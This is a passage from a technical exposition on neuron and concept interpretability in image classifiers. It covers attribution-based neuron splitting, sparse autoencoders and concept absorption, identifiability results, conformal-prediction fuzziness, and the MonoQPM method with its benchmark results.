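The distance between two photographs depends on everything the layer detects, including things that have no bearing on the neuron. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, therefore cluster attributions instead of activations. For neuron k, the attribution of feature i in the layer below is

R_i = A_i × ∂A_k/∂A_i,

where A_i is the feature's activation and the derivative measures how strongly neuron k depends on it. A feature that is active but doesn't affect the neuron gets an attribution of zero.

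Suppose the peacock-and-van neuron adds up two features from the layer below, "eyespots" and "windscreen", and ignores a third, "grass":

| Photograph | Activations (eyespots, windscreen, grass) | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| peacock on grass | (4, 0, 6) | (4, 0, 0) |
| peacock on gravel | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| van on grass | (0, 4, 6) | (0, 4, 0) |

The activations for the peacock on grass are closer to those for the van on grass (distance 5.7) than to those for the other peacock (distance 6). The attributions for the two peacocks are identical, and those for the van are 5.7 away.

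Dreyer and colleagues compute attributions for the 100 photographs that activate a neuron most and divide them into two groups with k-means. Each group becomes a "virtual neuron". For a new photograph, they compute the attributions again and assign the neuron's activation to the nearest group. The network doesn't change. If a photograph contained both a peacock and a van, the method would still assign the activation to only one virtual neuron.

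They tested the method on the second-to-last layer of three ResNets. As a substitute for human judgement, they cropped each photograph to the part that mattered for the neuron and compared the crops with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Attribution produced tighter and better separated groups than activation did in all three networks, whether there were two, three, four or five groups.

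In ResNet-50, splitting markedly improved a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons, and Dreyer and colleagues consider most of the others fairly monosemantic. O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they analysed, but they used a different network and criterion.

CLIP is an imperfect way to assess whether a neuron detects one thing or several. For example, one neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in toy windmills and in dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, although the neuron may detect the same thing in both. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether disentanglement should separate what looks different to people or what differs for the network.

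Class membership can also distort the groups. When many of a neuron's top photographs show one class, such as lacewings, both methods may put that class in one group and everything else in the other, even if the neuron responds to something the classes share.

### Sparse autoencoders

Both methods start from a single neuron, so they can miss a concept that no neuron responds to strongly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead looks for all of a layer's concepts at once. It is a small network that rebuilds the layer's activations from a longer list of numbers, called latents, only a few of which are active for any given input.

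Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, set out the standard form. The encoder turns the activations x into latents a, and the decoder turns the latents into a reconstruction x̂:

a = Act(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec.

The vectors b are constants that the SAE learns. Each column of W_dec is a direction in feature space, and the reconstruction adds up these directions in proportion to the latents. The function Act makes the latents sparse, and the two common versions do this differently:

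- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero. Its loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|a_i|, so λ determines how much activity costs.
- A Top-K SAE keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Its loss is only ‖x − x̂‖², because the rule already enforces sparsity.

In a Top-K SAE, whether a latent is active depends on the other latents. A crest latent may have a positive value before the selection but be set to zero because K others are larger. A concept can therefore be present even when its latent is inactive.

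An SAE for the two features of the earlier example could have three latents, with the three vectors at 120 degrees as its encoder and decoder. A photograph with only a crest then gives the latents (1, 0, 0) and an exact reconstruction. Each concept has its own latent, although the layer had too few features for that. When crest and red are both present, a ReLU encoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which rebuilds the features at half their size. The SAE therefore depends on the same sparsity that made the overlap tolerable.

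### Concepts that split or go missing

A larger SAE may replace one broad latent with several narrower ones. Zhang, Lin and Lee describe the narrow latents as together activating on the same inputs as the broad one, with few inputs activating more than one of them. Sparsity discourages overlap, which would make several latents active at once. Splitting isn't always an error, since people also distinguish narrower concepts within broader ones. But in an image classifier, it could turn a shared concept such as "red" back into class-specific ones such as "red bird" and "red car".

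Researchers often test for splitting in language models with an easily checked concept, the first letter of a word. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a test in which a small classifier first finds the latent that best detects words starting with S, for example, and then adds more latents. If the added latents raise the F1 score by more than 0.03, the concept counts as split. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of S-words detected, and has a maximum of 1. The paper counts a letter as represented once its F1 exceeds 0.4, which still allows many mistakes.

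Absorption is harder to notice. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of an SAE with one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". The general latent should fire on "short" but doesn't, because the specific latent fires instead. Someone who looks at the general latent's strongest examples sees only S-words and has no reason to suspect that some are missing.

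The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activations for "short" are p + c. An SAE can rebuild them with two latents at strength 1, so the sum in the penalty is 2. It can also rebuild them exactly with one latent in the combined direction (p + c)/√2 at strength √2, which lowers the sum to about 1.41. In this second solution, the "starts with S" latent stays off for "short" but still activates for other S-words.

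Measured rates of absorption depend on the definition. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a case as fully absorbed only if the concept's main latents are practically zero and another latent accounts for at least 40 per cent of the activation along the concept's direction. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* describes a score that measures the fraction of a concept's cases that the main latent misses but other latents cover. If the S latent misses three S-words in ten and others cover them, the score is 30 per cent. The paper infers from benchmark results that SAEs with few active latents have high scores.

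*C²R* (2026) adds a training term intended to reduce both problems. It reports the absorption rate for each letter in an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. The rate was below 0.1 for the rare letters Q, J and X, and tended to be slightly higher for more common letters. The rank correlation between letter frequency and absorption was 0.40. The ordinary correlation, 0.30, was not statistically significant with only 26 letters.

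Sparsity can also merge related concepts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider k concepts that are active together and share a direction, as apple, banana and pear share "fruit". They too use the word "absorption", but for the case where these concepts collapse into the shared direction. Suppose each active latent costs λ and each concept's distinctive part has squared length α². Separate latents cost kλ in total. A single shared latent costs λ plus an error of kα². Sharing is therefore cheaper when

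λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With three concepts and α = 0.5, the boundary is at λ = 0.375. At λ = 0.3, the loss is 0.90 with separate latents and 1.05 with a shared one. At λ = 0.5, the losses are 1.50 and 1.25. In all 30 settings tested on synthetic data, the formula predicted the switch between the two solutions to within 15 per cent. Real concepts rarely share a direction so neatly, so the boundary is more useful for explaining why merging happens than for choosing λ.

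### Adding concept labels

Labels can fix the meaning of some latents in advance. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines labelled "concept tokens" with unlabelled "free tokens". A vision-language model labels each concept as present or absent in a photograph, and a segmentation model marks where it is. The labels therefore include any mistakes these models make.

The first part of the Concept-SAE learns to predict both labels from a layer's feature maps. Its second part learns to rebuild the feature maps from these predictions alone. Ding and colleagues then freeze both parts and train the free tokens, with a sparsity penalty, to rebuild what is left. This order fits the labelled concepts to the features before the free tokens.

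One test of whether the Concept-SAE's concept tokens contain unrelated information used facial concepts and photographs of celebrities. The error in rebuilding the background was divided by the error in rebuilding the face, so the ratio should be high if the tokens carry information only about faces. In three layers of a ResNet-18, the ratio was 1.40 to 1.47 for the Concept-SAE and 0.98 to 1.02 for a concept embedding model. The comparison favours the Concept-SAE because the embedding model had no labels for location. A ratio near 1.4 shows that the background was rebuilt less accurately than the face, but it doesn't show that the tokens contain no information about the background.

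The free tokens are as hard to interpret as ordinary latents. Ding and colleagues found meaningful ones by searching manually, which doesn't show how many of the others have a clear meaning.

### What activations alone can't determine

Without labels, many sets of concepts can fit the same data. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved that for any set of independent factors that could have produced the data, another set produces exactly the same data, even though each new factor depends on all the old ones, so more data of the same kind can't help us choose between them.

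In the simplest case, two concepts, crest size and redness, vary independently and follow bell curves of the same width. The mixtures (crest − red)/√2 and (crest + red)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curves, so one cannot tell from the data which pair is the original.

The answer changes if both concepts are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The photographs then fill a square, and the mixtures lie along its diagonals. When crest + red is at its maximum of 2, crest − red must be 0, so the mixtures are no longer independent. Assuming that the concepts are independent therefore rules the mixtures out.

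Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, generalise this reasoning. They separate assumptions about how the concepts are distributed from assumptions about how the concepts produce the features, then ask which transformations of the concepts satisfy both sets. Under some technical conditions, any rival explanation must come from one of these transformations. If the transformations only reorder the concepts, the activations identify the concepts up to relabelling.

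They apply the method to two classical cases, both of which assume that the features are a linear function of the concepts:

- **Independent concepts.** The concepts are statistically independent, each has a variance of 1, at most one follows a bell curve, and different concept values always produce different features. The activations then identify the concepts up to relabelling. (Strictly, the sign of each concept remains open too, because replacing crest by −crest satisfies the same conditions.)
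- **Sparse concepts.** At most s concepts are active at once, and any 2s of the concept directions are linearly independent. The activations then identify the concepts up to relabelling and scale.

The second condition excludes ambiguous sums. If two different combinations of s concepts gave the same features, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2s directions that adds up to zero. The three directions at 120 degrees meet the condition for s = 1, since any two of them are independent. They fail it for s = 2, because crest and red together give (0.5, 0.87), the same features as a wheel with strength −1. Requiring strengths to be nonnegative removes this ambiguity, but not every ambiguity in larger sets.

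Most photographs don't meet the assumptions behind either result. One result requires the concepts to be independent, but crests and red plumage often occur together. The other, for sparse concepts, assumes that every combination of up to s concepts can occur, but a crest and a folding roof seldom appear in the same photograph. Both also assume unlimited data. Even when all these conditions hold, the recovered concepts have no names.

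Squires and Ravikumar note that the usual SAE lacks the guarantee because it requires sparse latents and a linear decoder but doesn't restrict which directions the decoder can learn. Researchers can check the directions after training. In practice, SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights can extract very different latents from the same activations.

### Comparing discovered concepts with labelled ones

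If activations can't determine the right decomposition, labelled concepts can at least serve as a partial check. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compare SAEs with concept bottleneck models (CBMs). Both learn a set of directions and give each direction a strength that can't be negative. The points that such a method can represent form a cone:

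{Σ_i α_i d_i, with every α_i ≥ 0},

where d_i are the learned directions. Rocchi and colleagues don't expect the two cones to be equal, because an SAE should find many concepts that no one has labelled. They ask whether a few SAE directions, added together with positive weights, can recover each direction of the CBM. Their "coverage" score measures how much of the CBM's directions the SAE recovers in this way.

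The results below compare trained SAEs with untrained ones whose directions were random. The model is a ResNet-50, and the SAEs are Top-K SAEs with twice as many latents as the layer has features.

| Measure | Birds: trained | Birds: random | ImageNet: trained | ImageNet: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Predictability (R²) | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Agreement on active concepts (F1) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
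| Average best match | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The random SAEs have much higher coverage. Directions scattered at random can surround the origin, and their cone then contains almost the whole space. For example, the three vectors at 120 degrees cover the whole plane, whatever they represent. High coverage alone is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found human concepts.

R² measures how well a linear formula can predict all the CBM's concept values from all the latents. On the birds, even the random SAE reaches 0.85, so the trained SAE's high score is weak evidence that training helped. On ImageNet, the difference between the trained and random SAEs is much larger.

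The last two rows measure how well individual latents match individual concepts. For F1, each latent is assigned to the CBM concept it most resembles, and the 20 most active entries in each model are then compared for each photograph. The average best match measures how strongly each latent correlates with its closest concept, in direction and in activity. The trained SAEs score higher than the random ones, but their scores are still low. This is partly inevitable, because the average includes latents that have no labelled concept to match. Even so, the high R² and low F1 together suggest that the latents contain the labelled information but do not arrange it as one concept per latent.

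Giving the SAE more active latents improved coverage, R² and F1, but single directions matched the CBM's less closely. Making the SAE larger raised coverage and R² but slightly lowered the other scores. Rocchi and colleagues recommend about twice as many latents as features. They also favour ReLU SAEs and SAEs with learned thresholds, partly for their high coverage, though the results for random SAEs weaken that reason.

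The reference is itself flawed because Rocchi and colleagues mainly used a jointly trained CBM, the kind most prone to leakage. An SAE may partly agree with it because both contain information about the class. But other types of CBM led to similar conclusions, and replacing the labelled concepts with random ones lowered all the scores. They present the comparison as a check for expected concepts, not a test of whether the whole decomposition is correct.

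### When the network doesn't use the latents

Even an SAE whose latents match labelled concepts describes the network from outside, because later layers continue to use the original features. Consider an SAE trained on the last features of an image classifier. Write e = x − x̂ for the part of the features that it fails to rebuild, and w_c for the decision layer's weights for class c. The class's logit is

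w_c · x = w_c · b_dec + Σ_i a_i (w_c · d_i) + w_c · e.

The sum in the middle gives each latent's contribution to the class, so it can serve as an explanation. The last term, the error, is left unexplained. Suppose the latents give the cardinal a lead of 0.4 over the blue jay, while the error term favours the jay by 0.6. The network then predicts the jay, although the explanation supports the cardinal. This can happen even when the reconstruction error is small, because the SAE's loss ignores which directions affect the decision.

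The latents might also reflect the data more than the network. Zhang, Lin and Lee cite evidence that SAEs find seemingly interpretable latents even in untrained language models with random weights. Finding a latent for "crest" therefore doesn't show that the network learned to detect crests or uses them to recognise cardinals.

Ding and colleagues call ordinary SAE analysis correlational for a related reason. Researchers can change a latent and observe the output, but they can't easily interpret the result if the latent's meaning is unclear or mixed. In the plane with three concepts, adding the crest vector to the features raises the crest readout by 1 but also lowers the red and wheel readouts by 0.5 each before the ReLU, so a change in the output could come from any of the three concepts.

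QPM's final step has no reconstruction error because its decision layer uses the features themselves. But describing the two meanings of a mask-or-roof feature separately doesn't remove the convertible's stray point. Splitting the feature removes that point only if the split changes the features the decision layer uses.

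## Splitting a shared feature: one concept per class or several

In Norrenbrock and colleagues' QPM, a class's score is the plain sum of its five features. A feature that mixes two concepts therefore adds the same amount to the score of every class that uses it, whichever concept the photograph shows. For MonoQPM, they split the features of a finished QPM into concepts and recompute the scores. They must decide which of a feature's concepts each class gets, and whether a class can have more than one.

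Suppose the cardinal, blue jay, convertible and van classes all use one feature, which fires on crests and on wheels. Its value is 3 when it fires and 0 otherwise. A split replaces this feature with a crest concept for the birds and a wheel concept for the cars. For a photograph that shows a cardinal and no car, the table gives the points each class gets from its other features, then its logit and probability before and after the split.

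| Class | Other features | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 6 | 9 | 87.4% | 9 | 88.0% |
| Blue jay | 4 | 7 | 11.8% | 7 | 11.9% |
| Convertible | 1 | 4 | 0.59% | 1 | 0.03% |
| Van | 0 | 3 | 0.22% | 0 | 0.01% |

The split makes both cars about 20 times less likely. But the cardinal was already much more likely than either car, so the loss falls only from 0.135 to 0.127. In a real model, stray points go to many more classes. The mixed dataset CUBCars has 396 classes, so a QPM that gives each class five of 50 features uses each feature for about 40 classes on average.

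### How the split model scores a photograph

The network stays frozen, so no part of it computes separate values for crests and wheels. Norrenbrock and colleagues infer which concept is present from the QPM's own logits. Let Y_d be the classes that use feature d, and Y_c those among them that have concept c. The value of the concept is

f_c = f_d if the highest logit in Y_c equals the highest logit in Y_d, and f_c = μ_d otherwise,

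where μ_d is the feature's value when it finds no evidence. In the example, the cardinal has the highest logit of the four classes and has the crest concept, so "crest" gets the value 3 and "wheel" gets 0. A class's new logit is again a sum over its five features. If the class has several concepts from one feature, only the highest of their values counts.

Under the rule, all five of the predicted class's features keep their values because its logit is the highest. The other classes' logits stay the same or fall, provided that no feature is below its off value. Even a split that makes no sense therefore leaves the network's prediction unchanged. Accuracy can't show whether a split is good, so Norrenbrock and colleagues measure what happens to the other classes instead.

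### Conformal prediction

To measure these false scores, they use conformal prediction, the method that CHiQPM uses to return a group of classes that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when class y fits photograph x badly.
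2. Compute the score of the correct class for n labelled photographs that the network has not trained on. These are the calibration photographs.
3. Choose an error rate α, and take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the calibration scores run from lowest to highest. This is the threshold.
4. For a new photograph, return every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

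With nine calibration photographs and an error rate of 20 per cent, the threshold is the eighth-lowest score. The sets then contain the right class at least 80 per cent of the time, if the new photographs come from the same source as the calibration ones. This rate is an average, so the sets may miss some species more often than others.

The guarantee holds for any score, even random numbers, but a poor score needs large sets to achieve it. The size of the sets therefore shows how good the scores are.

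One of the two scores Norrenbrock and colleagues use is the threshold score (THR), 1 − p_y, where p_y is the model's probability for class y. *Trustworthy Classification through Rank-Based Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) notes that THR gives the smallest possible prediction sets on average if the probabilities are correct. But according to Angelopoulos and Bates, it tends to miss the right class too often on hard groups of photographs and too rarely on easy ones.

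Adaptive prediction sets (APS) are designed to correct this. The APS score is the sum of the probabilities from the most likely class down to and including y. Before the split, the jay's APS score in the cardinal photograph is 0.874 + 0.118 = 0.992.

APS is very sensitive to small false scores. Suppose two birds have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10, and 50 cars have about 0.002 each. With a threshold of 0.95, the APS set contains both birds and about 25 cars. If a split lowers every car's logit by 3, the cars' total probability falls to about 0.006. The first bird's APS score is then 0.884 and the second's is 0.994, so the set contains only the first bird. A THR set that admits every class with a probability of at least 0.05 contains the same two birds before and after the split. The split also changes the calibration scores, and with them the thresholds, so the real reduction in set size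 would be smaller.

Norrenbrock and colleagues use APS as their main measure because they expect most interference in the unlikely classes, where false scores can enlarge an APS set considerably.

### Fuzziness

The size of a set depends on the chosen error rate. Observed fuzziness, a measure that Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016), in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*, introduced, removes this dependence. Each wrong class gets a p-value:

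p(x, y) = (1 + the number of calibration scores that are at least s(x, y)) / (n + 1).

Fuzziness is the sum of the p-values of all the wrong classes, averaged over the test photographs. Suppose there are nine calibration scores and a photograph has two wrong classes. If two of the nine scores are at least as high as the score of one wrong class, its p-value is 0.3. If the other wrong class's score is higher than all nine, its p-value is 0.1, and the fuzziness for that photograph is 0.4.

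A class is in the prediction set whenever its p-value is above the error rate α. Fuzziness is therefore the number of wrong classes in the set, averaged over all error rates from 0 to 1. A fuzziness of 2.75 means the sets contain 2.75 wrong classes on average.

Vovk and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, fuzziness is lowest when the score ranks classes by their true probability given the photograph. Fuzziness therefore measures how well a model estimates class probabilities, which a model can do without any features that people could name. On the birds, the ordinary ResNet-50 has a THR fuzziness of 0.65, well below the QPM's 1.18, even though each of its classes uses all 2,048 features. Fuzziness can be evidence about concepts only when the compared models are different splits of the same QPM.

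Even then, APS sets can shrink for reasons unrelated to concepts. Dividing all logits by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax makes the probabilities more or less extreme without changing the order of the classes. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, did this with a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. A temperature of 1.52 increased the average APS set from 5.31 to 9.14 classes at 90 per cent coverage, while the average THR set shrank from 1.62 to 1.57. *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why lower temperatures lead to smaller APS sets.

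Splitting a feature, like lowering the temperature, widens the gap between the predicted class and the unlikely ones. Norrenbrock and colleagues therefore compared MonoQPM with the same QPM at a range of temperatures. MonoQPM lowered both APS and THR fuzziness, whereas changing the temperature lowered one but raised the other. They call a split useful if it lowers APS fuzziness without raising the log-loss (the cross-entropy on test photographs), and excellent if it also lowers THR fuzziness.

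### One concept per class: clustering the classes

Norrenbrock and colleagues' baseline, a simpler method, uses the ordinary network from which the QPM was made. That network's dense decision layer has a list of 2,048 weights for each class, and these lists contain much information about which classes are related. For each QPM feature, the method measures the distance between the weight lists of every pair of classes that use the feature.

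It then applies Ward's method of hierarchical clustering. Every class starts in its own group. At each step, the method merges the two groups whose merger least increases the total squared distance between each class and its group's average.

Suppose the lists had only two weights: (3, 0) for the cardinal, (3, 1) for the jay, (0, 3) for the convertible and (0, 4) for the van. Merging the two birds adds 0.5 to the total variation within groups, as does merging the two cars. Merging the birds with the cars would add another 18. Dividing the feature's classes into birds and cars therefore removes 18 of the 19 units of variation, and dividing them further can remove only the remaining 1.

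The researcher chooses the total number of concepts for the whole model. The method then keeps splitting whichever feature's split reduces variation the most until it reaches that number. The average feature has two concepts in the one-split version and three in the two-split version. Within each feature, a class has exactly one concept.

Norrenbrock and colleagues varied the number of concepts on CUBCars and found that both kinds of fuzziness had a local minimum at about two per feature. One would expect this if many features combine something found in birds with something found in cars.

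They nevertheless raise four objections to the method:

- It rules out shared concepts, because a class can't have two concepts from the same feature.
- It favours good predictions by design, because it groups similar classes whether or not they have a concept in common.
- It needs the dense weights of the ordinary network.
- It has no direct way to find out how many concepts a feature contains.

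A small example shows the problem that allowing only one concept per class can create. A feature fires on red eyes and on hooked beaks. Species A has a red eye, species C has a hooked beak, and species B has both. Clustering has put B in the red-eye group with A. A photograph of a bird of species B shows its beak but not its eye, and the network scores C slightly higher than B. As before, the feature has the value 3 when it is on.

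| Species | Logit before | One concept per class | Several concepts per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (red eye) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B (both), the correct answer | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| C (hooked beak) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Loss | 1.33 | 4.02 | 1.31 |

C has the highest logit, so the model treats the beak as present. If B can have only the red-eye concept, it loses 3 points for a beak that is in the photograph, and the loss triples. If B can have both concepts, only A loses points.

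Allowing several concepts also has a drawback. When B has the highest logit, both concepts count as present and A and C both keep their points, so the model behaves as if nobody had split the feature.

### Several concepts per class: MonoQPM

MonoQPM starts from individual photographs instead of class weights. For each feature, it does the following:

1. Take the training photographs of all classes that use the feature, keeping only those that the QPM classifies correctly.
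2. Describe each photograph by which units in the network's inner layers are active.
3. Compress each description to a single number.
4. Fit bell curves to these numbers and treat each curve as a concept.
5. Give each class every concept that a sufficient share of its photographs belongs to.

In step 2, MonoQPM records the fraction of cells in each feature map that have a positive value. If 12 of a map's 49 cells are positive, the entry is 0.24, however large the values are. The idea comes from spline theory, which describes how a network with ReLUs divides the space of possible photographs into regions, each with its own pattern of active and inactive units. Norrenbrock and colleagues hypothesise that photographs showing different concepts of the same feature lie in different regions.

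MonoQPM joins the entries from the first layer up to some layer D. Including more layers adds information at first, but the last layers increasingly encode only the class. To choose D, it computes the participation ratio of each layer's entries,

PR = (Σ_i σ_i)² / Σ_i σ_i²,

where the singular values σ_i measure how much the photographs vary in each independent direction. The ratio estimates how many directions matter. Three equal singular values give exactly 3, while values of 8 and 1 give 1.25. MonoQPM sets D at the last local peak of this ratio before its overall peak. In tests on the birds, including the final 30 per cent of the network led to more concepts but worse predictions.

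Step 3 has two parts. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the photographs vary most, as many as the participation ratio indicates. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) then uses the class labels to find the one direction that maximises

(variance between the class averages) / (variance within the classes).

Suppose the class averages have a variance of 4 along one direction and 0.25 along another, and the variance within the classes is 1 along both. LDA selects the first direction, because the classes lie farther apart there relative to the spread within each class. It then describes each photograph by a single number, its position along that direction.

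In step 4, MonoQPM fits mixtures of one, two, three or more bell curves (Gaussian mixture models) and keeps the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion:

BIC(m) = (3m − 1) ln n − 2 ln L,

where m is the number of curves, n the number of photographs and L the likelihood of the data under the fitted mixture. The factor 3m − 1 counts the mixture's adjustable numbers: m averages, m variances and m − 1 independent proportions. CUB-2011 has about 30 training photographs per species, so a feature that serves 20 species has up to 600. Each extra curve then adds 3 × ln 600 = 19.2 to the penalty, and it is worth including only if it raises ln L by more than 9.6. Statisticians conventionally regard a BIC difference of 10 as very strong evidence. The differences behind MonoQPM's splits are typically about ten times as large, which Norrenbrock and colleagues take as further evidence of polysemanticity.

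The fitted curves give each photograph a probability of belonging to each concept. In step 5, MonoQPM averages these probabilities over the photographs of a class and assigns the class every concept whose average is at least 1/(2m). With two concepts, the threshold is 0.25, so a class with averages of 0.95 and 0.05 gets one concept, and a class with 0.6 and 0.4 gets both.

In one bird model, MonoQPM split a feature into two concepts, one for gulls and other white seabirds and one for sparrows. The parakeet auklet had averages of 0.66 and 0.34, so it received both. These averages could mean either that two thirds of the auklet photographs resemble the seabirds and one third the sparrows, or that most of them lie somewhere in between.

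The whole procedure takes a few minutes on CUB-2011 and almost 12 hours on ImageNet.

### Results with a ResNet-50

The table compares the unsplit QPM with both methods. Lower values are better throughout.

| Dataset | Measure | QPM | Clustering, one split | Clustering, two splits | MonoQPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-2011 | APS fuzziness | 2.75 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| | THR fuzziness | 1.18 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.03 |
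| | Log-loss | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Stanford Cars | APS fuzziness | 1.92 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.47 |
| | THR fuzziness | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| | Log-loss | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| CUBCars | APS fuzziness | 3.82 | 2.71 | 2.68 | 2.69 |
| | THR fuzziness | 1.31 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.18 |
| | Log-loss | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet | APS fuzziness | 20.46 | 17.03 | 17.00 | 16.45 |
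| | THR fuzziness | 9.73 | 10.20 | 11.28 | 9.33 |
| | Log-loss | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.46 | 1.36 |

MonoQPM found 2.58 concepts per feature on the birds, 2.38 on the cars, 2.64 on CUBCars and 4.93 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, its APS sets at 88 per cent coverage were 66 per cent as large as the QPM's.

One concept per class is enough to get almost all of the improvement in APS fuzziness on the birds. MonoQPM lowered the fuzziness by 28 per cent and one-split clustering by 27 per cent. On Stanford Cars, clustering lowered it more than MonoQPM did. MonoQPM's advantage is in the other two measures. On the birds, clustering raised the log-loss, as it did for species B in the example, while MonoQPM left it unchanged.

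Norrenbrock and colleagues repeated the comparison for QPMs with different numbers of features in total and per class. One-split clustering raised THR fuzziness by 4 per cent on average on the birds and by 5 per cent on an aircraft dataset. MonoQPM lowered it by 8 per cent on the birds and 4 per cent on the aircraft. Both methods lowered it by about 7 per cent on Stanford Cars.

These figures don't isolate the effect of allowing several concepts, because the two methods differ in what they cluster and in how many concepts they find. MonoQPM's threshold allows a cleaner comparison. If a feature has two concepts, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 gives every class only one of them, except in a tie. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that MonoQPM had lower fuzziness than the QPM at every threshold they tried. THR fuzziness was near its best at the threshold they use, but APS fuzziness generally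 improved with stricter separation. The case for several concepts per class therefore depends on THR fuzziness and log-loss, since the exclusive assignment would look slightly better by APS fuzziness alone.

A split doesn't always lower fuzziness. Norrenbrock and colleagues also ran their procedure on patch descriptions from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network, weighted by where the feature was active. On the birds, this produced 2.73 concepts per feature, close to MonoQPM's number, but raised APS fuzziness to 3.52 and THR fuzziness to 2.56. A bad split can raise fuzziness because it lowers the correct class's score whenever the network scores a class from another group higher. On CUBCars, the same descriptions lowered APS fuzziness from 3.82 to 2.92 but left THR fuzziness at 1.31, so a lower APS value alone is weak evidence of a good split.

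### Separating birds from cars

CUBCars combines the 200 bird species of CUB-2011 with the 196 car models of Stanford Cars. Norrenbrock and colleagues assume that birds and cars share no concept except colour. Most car models come in many colours, so a feature used for both birds and cars almost certainly contains at least two concepts. Many features in the QPMs trained on this dataset were used for both.

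For each concept, they take every pair of classes that have it and compute the share of pairs in which both classes are birds or both are cars. The split's score is the average of this share over all concepts.

| Network | QPM | Clustering, one split | Clustering, two splits | MonoQPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

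MonoQPM separated the birds from the cars completely in all three networks. The method doesn't force this result, because it allows a class to have several concepts and has no information about which dataset a class comes from.

The result is less conclusive about what the features detect. Birds and cars differ in almost everything that the inner layers respond to, including feathers, metal, branches and roads. MonoQPM uses the activity of all units in the chosen layers, whether or not they influence the feature it is splitting. A feature might fire on any small, round, shiny object, such as a bird's eye or a headlight. The inner activations would still form one cluster for birds and one for cars, so MonoQPM would split a feature that detects only one concept. The score would still be perfect, because it assumes that birds and cars have nothing in common but colour. PURE, the method that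 splits neurons in dense networks, reduces this problem by clustering photographs according to what made the neuron fire.

The same difficulty arises with birds. Norrenbrock and colleagues show a feature that MonoQPM split into one concept for white water birds and one for birds that resemble flycatchers. They say that the feature could respond to the eyes of all these birds or to particular properties of each group, and that one can't tell which by looking at the photographs. They take the two clear clusters in the activations as support for the split, but the clusters could also come from the rest of the bird.

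### Results with other networks

The next table gives MonoQPM's effect on other networks. Each entry shows the value before and after the split.

| Network and dataset | APS fuzziness | THR fuzziness | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CUB-2011 | 3.06 → 2.25 | 1.50 → 1.34 | 0.79 → 0.80 |
| Inception-v3, CUB-2011 | 3.81 → 3.28 | 1.97 → 1.88 | 0.85 → 0.89 |
| Inception-v3, Stanford Cars | 2.37 → 2.07 | 1.50 → 1.53 | 0.50 → 0.52 |
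| Inception-v3, CUBCars | 4.79 → 3.94 | 3.00 → 2.87 | 0.72 → 0.72 |
| Swin-tiny, CUB-2011 | 1.56 → 1.38 | 1.33 → 1.36 | 0.81 → 0.87 |

APS fuzziness fell every time, but MonoQPM was less reliable than with the ResNet-50 at not raising the log-loss, a condition Norrenbrock and colleagues set. On the birds, Inception-v3's log-loss rose slightly more with MonoQPM than with one-split clustering (0.89 against 0.88). With Swin-tiny, a small vision transformer, MonoQPM raised both log-loss and THR fuzziness, though less than clustering did. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that MonoQPM is weaker with Swin-tiny because the network doesn't use ReLUs, so the signs of its activations have no comparable meaning.

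### Whether MonoQPM avoids the objections to clustering

Norrenbrock and colleagues state that MonoQPM has none of the drawbacks of clustering. It clearly avoids the first, since a class can have several concepts from one feature. It is less clear whether MonoQPM avoids the other three.

Clustering favours prediction because it groups similar classes. MonoQPM also uses class information, because LDA finds the direction that best separates the classes. Classes with similar inner activations end up close together along that direction and tend to get the same concept. If LDA placed 20 species in two clusters, one of large birds and one of small birds, MonoQPM would find two concepts even if the feature detected the same black wing in all of them.

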